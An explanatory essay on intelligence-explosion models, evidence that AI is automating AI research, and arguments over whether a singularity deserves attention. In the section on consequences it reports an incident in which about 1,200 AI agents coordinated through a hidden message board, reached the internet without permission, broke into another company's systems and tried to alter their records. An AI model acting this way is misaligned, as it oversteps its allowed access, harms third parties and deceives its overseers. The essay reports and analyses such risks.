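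If r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. The model then has a mathematical singularity, a date on which A becomes infinite.

### Where r comes from

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research in 1995 that most of this work starts from:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how well added researchers combine. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 52% if λ is 0.6, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by 24% each time A doubles.

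With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model always slows down. AI could change that by supplying the researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord sets out how. Suppose AI does all the research, and A measures how efficiently it uses computing power. The number of AI researchers is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives

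rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.2. When A doubles, the company has twice as many AI researchers, which by itself would make progress 52% faster. But ideas are now harder to find, which slows that pace by 24%. The growth rate is still 15% higher than before, so the next doubling takes 13% less time.

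Now suppose β is 0.8, so r is 0.8. Each doubling of A still brings the same gain from added researchers, but new ideas become harder to find, which cuts the growth rate by 43%. The net effect is a 13% fall in the growth rate. The process fizzles out, meaning that AI keeps improving but ever more slowly. The two cases look fairly similar at first. If the first doubling takes a year in both, A becomes 16 times larger after 3.3 years in the first case and after 5 years in the second.

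In this model AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

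### Improvement comes in rounds

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, and every small gain in A helps with research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a mathematical singularity is possible.

If every round takes at least three months, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite by that date. It can still grow much faster than exponentially. If A starts at 2 and each three-month round squares it, A reaches 65,536 after a year.

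A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. Generations of 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would all fit into two years, whereas the total length of generations of 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. If generation times shrink fast enough, even adding the same small amount to A in each generation would produce a singularity.

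In the standard equation, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity, but when improvement comes in rounds, such growth normally stays finite.

Ord illustrates shrinking generation times with a 1985 example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In it, computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Then AI researchers running on those computers take over. Their first doubling takes two years, but afterwards they run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, after which computing speed becomes infinite.

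The table compares this with a version in which every doubling takes at least three months. The figures are multiples of the starting speed.

| Years from the start | People do the research | AI does it, no minimum | AI does it, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | | 512 |
| 6 | 8 | | 8,192 |

With the minimum, growth accelerates for 3.5 years and then becomes exponential, with computers getting 16 times faster each year. This removes the singularity, but after six years computers are still about a thousand times faster than if people had kept doing the research.

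Solomonoff's example is also optimistic because it in effect sets λ to 1 and β to 0, which means researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never become harder to find. Chip companies have needed more and more researchers and money to keep improving chips at the same pace.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of self-improvement. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but if the model itself doesn't change, the gains probably run out soon. Developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. AI might greatly shorten all of these times without bringing any close to zero.

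### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can measure λ and β separately with much confidence, so researchers usually estimate their ratio, λ/β, called the returns to research. This ratio is roughly the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. It is above 1 exactly when r is above 1, and it is 1.5 and 0.75 in the two worked examples.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a new estimate and compares it with earlier ones, including those by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Davidson and Houlden (2025).

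| Estimate by | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above 1. The data behind them are also poor. Ho and Whitfill estimated research effort on language models by counting published papers on language processing, although language models also rely on ideas from computer vision. They had only an average rate for progress in efficiency, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

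Tadepalli's figure comes from comparing growth in the efficiency of AI models, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff at leading companies, about 2.4-fold. Since efficiency has grown only slightly faster than the effort that produces it, the returns are barely above 1. Estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten between sources, so this result could easily change.

His second condition for an explosion is that AI keeps taking over the research tasks people still do. If it only becomes more efficient at the tasks it already does, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research. If it takes over new tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work. He finds that AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

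When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. His model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which is the main point of dispute in this field.

### Whether computing power would block an explosion

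AI researchers test most ideas by training models. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of their ideas might have to wait to be tested. But more researchers could design experiments more carefully and choose the most promising ones, so they might need fewer chips for each discovery.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how readily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, and an intelligence explosion is possible without more chips. If it is below 1, chips limit progress, and growth can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

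Two models gave opposite answers. In the first, research depends on the total computing power available for it. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies responded by using far more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. In the second, research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that a single experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though computing power was getting cheaper. This gave an elasticity of about zero, meaning that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

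The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also had to assume that companies always spent a third as much on computing for research as on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over the decade.

Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, in which a shortage of computing power slows progress without stopping it. They estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on computing. In their model, adding researchers without adding chips therefore has only a third of the usual effect on the returns to research, which would put all their estimates of the returns below 1. In the worked example, λ would drop from 0.6 to 0.2, so r would fall from 1.2 to 0.8 and the explosion would die out.

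Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, argues that the feedback could still be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Eth and Davidson also considered AI that keeps speeding up its own training, which would let the same chips run more experiments if the experiments stayed the same size. But companies also use better algorithms to build more powerful models, and testing an idea at that scale can take as much computing as before.

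Researchers can partly avoid this bottleneck by testing ideas on small models. If experiments a thousandth of full size were reliable guides, a company could run a thousand times as many. But that would be a one-time gain. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

AI could also help produce more chips, and the explosion would then no longer depend on software alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, with higher economic output funding more of it. In one simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Ord's argument about generation times is a reason to doubt the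 infinite end point of such a model, but not necessarily the rapid growth before it.

Computing power is one possible bottleneck, and the need to do some steps in order is another. The standard model implies that a company could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. AI research has the same problem, since much of a training run consists of calculations that depend on earlier ones.

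Better tools can let more researchers work at once, and Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how fast those tools improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the usual prediction of an explosion stands. If they improve more slowly, the explosion could take longer, or growth might speed up but not keep accelerating indefinitely. Past growth rates can't show which will happen, because companies have rarely had more researchers than they could use.

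Experiments would be more informative. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find out when extra agents stop helping.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026. In October, Infobae reported from a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The amount of code contributed per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level.

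Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers research as well as code. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from general instructions while a person supervises. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks into categories and Claude rated how far each was automated, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off, but the rise since February is too large for small rating errors to explain.

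However, METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, not 45 times. A model by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) explains the gap. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. Anthropic's 26% measures only the share of tasks.

Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, one task after another. The job would take 74% as long, so it would go only 1.35 times as fast. In practice, Claude also helps with most of the other work, so the gain may be larger, but we can't calculate how much larger from the 26% share alone.

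Some of the added work is also worth less than the work people did before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a type of software error. An engineer estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on them, so Anthropic didn't save four years of work. The company also found that engineers couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so review became a bottleneck.

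Even if an AI company's staff really do work faster, AI progress speeds up by less than they do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates what would happen if everyone at an AI company worked four times faster with the same computing power for experiments. Research on algorithms would go about 2.15 times faster, but overall progress would go only about 1.75 times faster, because about a third of it comes from larger training runs. The result depends on how heavily research relies on computing power, and the other values that Redwood Research finds plausible give results from about 1.3 to 2.1 times.

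People still make most of the choices about what to study, but AI is getting better at this too. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, judged Claude's suggestion better than the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But when the person's choice was already good, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes its coding agents' performance in AI research as uneven.

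AI progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models' scores on its index of AI abilities began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024. Companies turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length around then, well before AI did much of their research. METR measured its own doubling against the period after this change, so the change can't explain the doubling. But another new training method could have a similar effect.

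Growth is explosive only if the pace of progress keeps rising as AI improves, even without more chips or staff, so a single doubling isn't enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as evidence that AI has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and calculates that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. That is a big assumption, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations don't establish that the pace will keep rising, because a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner.

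Even with better data, it will be hard to tell whether a singularity is coming. Ord points out that growth over a limited period can't confirm or rule one out, because what happens later can reverse the result. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points. Growth would be faster than exponential, but the measure would never become infinite. Many people who saw only the first three months would conclude that it was heading for infinity.

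### What "singularity" can reasonably mean

Few if any researchers who use these equations expect AI to become infinitely intelligent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that real-world conditions will slow growth long before a mathematical singularity, giving it an S-shaped curve.

Ord describes several limits that could make self-improvement level off. Neither silicon chips nor neural networks can keep becoming more efficient forever. Training data may lack information that nobody has written down. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some things, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. An intelligence explosion might stop well before reaching any of these limits, so there's no reason to assume it would end in something close to perfect intelligence.

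He thinks the most plausible explosion would begin with AI improving at the pace human researchers set. As AI took over the research, generation times would shrink and growth would accelerate. Once generation times couldn't shrink any further, growth would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, then level off as AI approached some limit.

Some measures of AI could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI stopped making mistakes on the kind of software tasks METR uses, its time horizon would in theory be infinite, because it would succeed at tasks of any length. It could still be poor at learning new skills or at work that the tasks don't cover.

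The most useful meaning of "singularity" is therefore a very large and fast rise in AI's abilities that ends at a finite level. Its size and speed matter more than whether r is slightly above or below 1. In the first table, AI becomes a thousand times better in about 6 years when r is 1.2 and in about 20 years when r is 0.8, although only the first case counts as an explosion. AI might also speed up research by a constant factor without ever setting off an explosion. If that factor were ten, companies would still make a decade of progress every year.

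## Whether the chance and the stakes justify attention at any date

Nobody knows whether AI's self-improvement would speed up or fizzle out, which makes a singularity very hard to predict. This uncertainty is much less of a problem for the claim that the singularity deserves serious thought regardless of when human-level AI arrives. That claim rests on an argument with three premises:

1. There is a real chance of an intelligence explosion within a period we have reason to care about.
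2. Its consequences would be very large, whether good or bad.
3. Thinking about it now could improve them.

If all three premises are true, the singularity deserves some serious thought now, as long as the effort is small compared with what it might achieve. The first two premises concern only how likely an explosion is and how much it would matter, while the third depends on what early work can do.

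### What "even a small chance" requires

Chalmers wrote that "if there is even a small chance that there will be a singularity", we should think about what forms it might take and whether we can influence the outcome. An intelligence explosion might cure all known diseases and end poverty, or it might lead to an arms race between machines and the end of the human race.

One can accept this reasoning without thinking a singularity is likely, naming a date, or judging whether the result would be good. Chalmers declined to make that last judgment. He thought, for example, that the replacement of people by machines would probably be bad from our point of view, but that one could argue it would be objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. We also don't have to know in advance that we could influence the outcome, since finding that out is part of the thinking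 he recommends.

The argument for giving the singularity serious thought requires a chance that isn't negligible. Without a lower limit on that chance, the same reasoning would justify worrying about any story with large enough stakes. Chalmers didn't say where the limit lies, but his own estimates were far above any plausible one.

He also said that the argument for an explosion could be worth studying even if no explosion ever happens, because it makes philosophers think harder about intelligence, values and personal identity.

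### The chance in rough numbers

The LEAP panel's dates for AGI are among the more cautious recent ones. The median expert on this Forecasting Research Institute panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the median expert gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these last three figures by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%.

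Multiplying medians gives only an approximate result. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 10%, 80% and 90% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 9%, 40% and 9%, with a median of 9%. The error is small if the people who are most confident in AGI also expect it soonest, which seems likely.

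The next step is to multiply by the chance that AGI would lead to an explosion.

| Chance that AGI leads to an explosion | AGI by 2039, then an explosion | AGI by 2050, then an explosion | AGI by 2065, then an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 10% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 25,000 | About 1 in 17,000 |

The dates are for AGI, and the explosion itself might come some years later.

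Researchers' estimates mostly fall within the first three rows. In the 2016 survey described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the middle half of respondents gave a chance between 1% and 25% that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of matching them. For explosive technological improvement in those two years, the middle half of estimates ranged from 5% to 50%.

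Moving the date from 2039 to 2065 triples the result, but raising the chance of an explosion from 1% to 50% multiplies it by fifty. So a person who wants to reject the first premise would do better to argue that an explosion is unlikely than that the date is later. If they accept the panel's dates, they would have to put the chance of an explosion below 1 in 4,000 to get the 2050 figure below 1 in 10,000.

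*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that even if all these probabilities are guesses, people have to choose using whatever rough expert judgments they have when doing nothing is itself one of the options. It gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch, though they too had no large trials to draw on. The argument seems right, although rough judgments are better at showing that a chance isn't negligible than at telling 2% from 20%.

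### How large the consequences would be

An intelligence explosion that stopped at a finite level could still compress years of AI progress into months. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that this could bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades early. The co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

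They also describe three dangers. Dangerous abilities could arrive faster than society can adapt. AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, for instance, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. People could also lose control of AI systems, or a single state or company could become too powerful for anyone else to restrain.

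Some evidence already supports the worry about control. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done.

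Chan and colleagues accept that the effects of an intelligence explosion might be smaller than they fear. Even very capable AI would have to wait for experiments and supply chains, and it might help defenders as much as attackers. Thorstad adds that destroying humanity is harder than people assume, since even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably not do it. But a catastrophe that humanity survived could still be enormous.

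The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked LEAP panelists how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and at 2% if progress is slow. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

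These answers allow a rough estimate of the stakes. The table gives a 4% chance of an explosion. If an explosion would add the same eight percentage points of risk that separate the two scenarios, the added chance of catastrophe is 4% × 8%, or 0.32%. Ten percent of the world's population is about 800 million people, so the expected toll is about 2.6 million deaths. If AGI has only a 1% chance of leading to an explosion, the expected toll is still about 260,000.

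The eight-point gap between the scenarios is a stand-in for the danger from an explosion, which the institute didn't ask about. The gap includes dangers that human-level AI would bring even without an explosion, but an explosion would also go well beyond the rapid scenario. The sum leaves out possible benefits, so it shows how much could depend on the outcome but not that an explosion would be bad overall.

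In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, 64% of respondents gave some chance both to extremely good long-run outcomes from high-level machine intelligence and to extremely bad ones, such as human extinction. The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad one at 5% or more.

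*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much an imaginary planner who cares about everyone's welfare would pay to remove a risk of extinction from AI. Even if the risk were about 1%, the planner would give up at least 10% of the world's consumption every year. But that figure is for removing the risk completely, which nobody is offering to do, so it doesn't show that the world should spend a tenth of its income on research that might reduce the risk only slightly.

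### Pascal's mugging

The best-known objection to reasoning from small chances is that it can justify anything. Yudkowsky named the problem in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. A few symbols can describe a number far too large to write out, so the reward a stranger promises can grow much faster than the promise's credibility falls.

In the dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), an unarmed mugger offers Pascal a reward for his wallet. Pascal always chooses the option with the most expected happy days, with no upper limit on how many he counts. Suppose he thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger can deliver. If the mugger offers a thousand quadrillion happy days, the expected gain is a thousand days, so Pascal should hand over the wallet. If Pascal becomes more doubtful, the mugger only has to raise the offer.

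Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes Bostrom's estimate that future civilization might support 10⁵² human lives. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point seems worth more than saving a billion people.

Tarsney proposes a different rule, stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Accepting the mugger's offer doesn't dominate keeping the wallet, because Pascal would almost certainly end up worse off. Tarsney argues that when people are already very uncertain about how good the world will be, this rule agrees with expected-value reasoning about moderate chances but doesn't require anyone to pursue tiny ones.

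The case for thinking about the singularity doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people who work on AI safety usually think they are reducing a risk of around 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, and argues that even 1 in 10,000 is too large to count as Pascalian. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* draws the line in a similar place, because people can reason tolerably well about chances of 1 in 10,000 but only confuse themselves with chances of 1 in a billion.

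No exact threshold for ignoring a small probability seems defensible. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to define one but describes the result as still a bit arbitrary. The size of the probability still matters in practice, because someone who ignores every 1-in-100 danger will probably suffer for it eventually, while someone who ignores every one-in-a-quadrillion danger almost certainly never will.

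*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) offers a more useful test than a single cutoff. Before acting on a small chance of disaster, we should be confident of a minimum for its probability and a maximum for its impact, and look for other dangers that matter as much or more. The mugger's offer fails this test because Pascal has no sensible minimum for the chance that the mugger is honest, and another stranger could promise the opposite. An intelligence explosion does much better, because its probability has at least a rough minimum and, if we count only people alive today, its impact has an obvious maximum. If LEAP's experts are right, few dangers matter more. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

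A subtler version of the objection concerns the chance that one person's actions will matter. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer, arguing that buying it has some minute chance of affecting humanity's future. A researcher could be in a similar position. If a thousand people could together remove a hundredth of the 0.32% risk calculated above, their work would have about a 1 in 31,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and each person's share of that chance would be about 1 in 31 million.

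People accept such odds whenever a precaution takes little effort, even if the reasoning sounds Pascalian. A seat belt has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving someone's life on any particular short trip, but it is still sensible to wear one. The comparison supports a modest effort by a modest number of people, though it would be much harder to justify a huge sacrifice this way. The odds also get worse if the thousand people achieve less than a hundredth.

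### Whether doubt should lower the priority

Thorstad argues that doubt about the singularity hypothesis should change what people do, including how urgently they pursue windfall clauses, in which AI companies agree to share extreme profits. He writes that these clauses deserve "herculean efforts" today if the hypothesis is right, but are less urgent, though still important, if AI develops more slowly.

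Thorstad is right that priority should fall as the probability falls. Lowering the chance of an intelligence explosion from 50% to 1% makes the expected stakes fifty times smaller, which could easily move the singularity below malaria or nuclear war on a list of the world's problems. But a problem doesn't have to be near the top of that list to deserve some thought. His low probability would defeat the argument only if it were *extremely* low. He gives good reasons to expect growth to level off, but they don't seem strong enough to justify odds of 4,000 to 1 against any explosion.

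The hypothesis he rejects is also especially demanding. He says some weaker claims about AI and economic growth "merit serious consideration", although he considers them highly contentious. His long, careful paper also shows that he gives serious thought to a hypothesis he thinks is false.

### Discounting distant events

Economists usually give a future harm less weight than the same harm today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm in 2050 counts for about half as much as one now, and a harm 150 years away counts for about 1/84 as much. So someone who expects human-level AI very late could accept that an intelligence explosion would be enormous and still give it little weight.

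How convincing this is depends on the reason for discounting. The usual reason is that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them, but that doesn't make their deaths matter less. Another reason is that some other disaster might destroy civilization first, which is legitimate but probably justifies a rate well below 3%. At 1%, the harm in 150 years still counts for more than a fifth as much as the same harm today. The remaining reason is caring less about people because they live later, which many philosophers consider a prejudice.

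Discounting also makes little difference if the danger is fairly near. The LEAP figures give about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, when most people alive today will probably still be living. At a 3% discount rate, the expected toll of 2.6 million deaths would fall to about 1.3 million if the harm came in 2050. A longer delay matters more. The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would accept a risk of immediate extinction only below 0.28%. If the danger might come fifty years later, the planner would accept roughly four times as much risk, up to about 1.2%, but would still reject anything higher.

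### Attention taken from present harms

Some critics think talk of a singularity distracts from the harm AI does now. Thorstad quotes an earlier AAAI panel, chaired by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, which regretted a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research" and overlook other issues. Thorstad suggests concentrating on problems with stronger evidence, such as bias, opaque decisions and disruption to jobs. Horvitz has since co-written a paper with Chan and others that calls for urgent attention to a possible intelligence explosion. The two positions may be consistent, since the panel was partly objecting to the neglect of other issues.

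The best reply is that the two kinds of concern often go together. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of respondents thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of AI worsening economic inequality. About 70% also wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. Some work serves both purposes. For example, methods that reveal why an AI rejected a loan application might also help reveal whether a more capable AI is deceiving its makers.

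A donation spent on AI research can't also buy mosquito nets, though, and Thorstad says that belief in the singularity helped move some charitable giving away from global health. The critics therefore have a good argument against giving the singularity most of the available resources. The survey's respondents took a similar position on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people actually want. Over half called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

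*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a more ambitious argument for concentrating on the present: AI could threaten our existence only through human frailty, and we already have other reasons to reduce the relevant human failings, so there is little need to devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence. But even if every disaster would involve some human failing, we may have to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

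### Four people and the word "regardless"

The easiest way to see whether the argument works regardless of dates is to consider four people with different views. Maya expects human-level AI in two years, and Olek expects it in 150. Ruth thinks it is almost certainly impossible. Dev expects it soon but doesn't believe it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

| Person | Human-level AI by 2100 | Explosion, if it arrives | Human-level AI by 2100, then an explosion |
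|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 99% | 20% | About 20% |
| Olek | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Ruth | 1 in a million | 20% | 1 in 5 million |
| Dev | 99% | 1% | About 1% |

Maya clearly has reason to think about the singularity. Olek has less reason, but a 2% chance this century is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascalian arguments. Although his median date is 150 years away, his timeline is spread out enough to leave some probability for much earlier dates. If he were certain that nothing would happen for 150 years, his reason to pay attention would depend on how much he cares about people who live then. He can accept the argument and give the possibility some thought while still believing, with 98% confidence, that there will be no intelligence explosion this century.

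Olek is unusually skeptical by current standards. 80,000 Hours (2025) notes that many people who doubt that AGI is close still expect it within a couple of decades. It quotes the AI policy researcher Helen Toner as saying that "even the skeptical view implies we're in for a wild decade or two".

The argument fails for Ruth if her figure is justified, because a 1 in 5 million chance is too small to deserve much attention at any date. But such a low figure is hard to justify. Suppose she relies on an argument that the brain does something no machine can reproduce, and allows a 1% chance that the argument contains a mistake. Suppose also that human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2100 if she is mistaken. Her overall chance of human-level AI is then at least 1 in 1,000, and her chance of an explosion at least 1 in 5,000. To keep her chance of human-level AI near one in a million, she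 would have to be almost certain that her reasoning is sound. If she is, she could still find the singularity philosophically interesting, as Chalmers does.

Dev's 1% gives him some reason to think about an explosion. If he lowered it to one in a million, the argument would fail for him as it does for Ruth, even though he expects human-level AI as soon as Maya does. He would still have reason to think hard about AI, because LEAP's experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophe in a scenario that requires AI to match or surpass the best people but not to build anything more intelligent.

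## Whether early thought helps, and which decisions depend on the date

The case for taking the singularity seriously also rests on a third premise, that thinking about it now could improve the outcome. The date matters more to this premise than to the ones about probability and stakes. If human-level AI is far off, people may learn much more about the problem by waiting, and if it is very close, they may have no time to use what they learn.

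### The message from the aliens

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, compares human-level AI to an alien visit in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells it, an advanced civilization emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

Yudkowsky uses an earlier version of the story in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that anyone who thinks it is too early to prepare for the aliens should have a schedule of what to do and how many years before the landing to start. Without one, he says, they are just procrastinating, and they should at least spend two hours looking for useful work before deciding that there isn't any.

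The comparison is imperfect because the aliens are certain to come, while an intelligence explosion may never happen. But people will build the AI themselves, so they may be able to change or delay it, which nobody on Earth can do with the aliens. The story is still a good answer to someone who thinks thirty years is too far away to bother, but it doesn't show that early preparation would work.

How early to start also depends on how long the preparation takes, which nobody knows. One reader commenting on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* predicted that researchers would not solve alignment within fifty years. If so, they should start now even if superhuman AI is certainly a century away. If alignment takes only three years, they could safely wait much longer.

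### Why there may be no agreed warning

Yudkowsky argues that people can't count on a clear sign that human-level AI is near, which would make waiting less attractive. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, no one reported it, even when they were coughing. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time.

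Yudkowsky thinks the students were more afraid of looking foolish than unsure about the fire. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but people leave the building anyway. He expects plenty of signs that human-level AI is coming but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign until human-level AI exists.

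Yudkowsky also uses examples from the history of technology to argue that not knowing how to build something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the forecasts were so wrong, and he accepts that other people said "fifty years" and were right.

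A sensible forecast may give no warning that human-level AI is about to arrive. Another reader's comment on the essay illustrates this with a twenty-sided die. It takes 20 rolls on average to get a 1, even just before the roll that succeeds. If human-level AI needed one more breakthrough that had a 5% chance of coming each year, a good forecaster would always expect to wait about 20 years, even in the year before it came. Real AI progress is less random than this, since researchers can measure trends, and forecast dates have moved closer.

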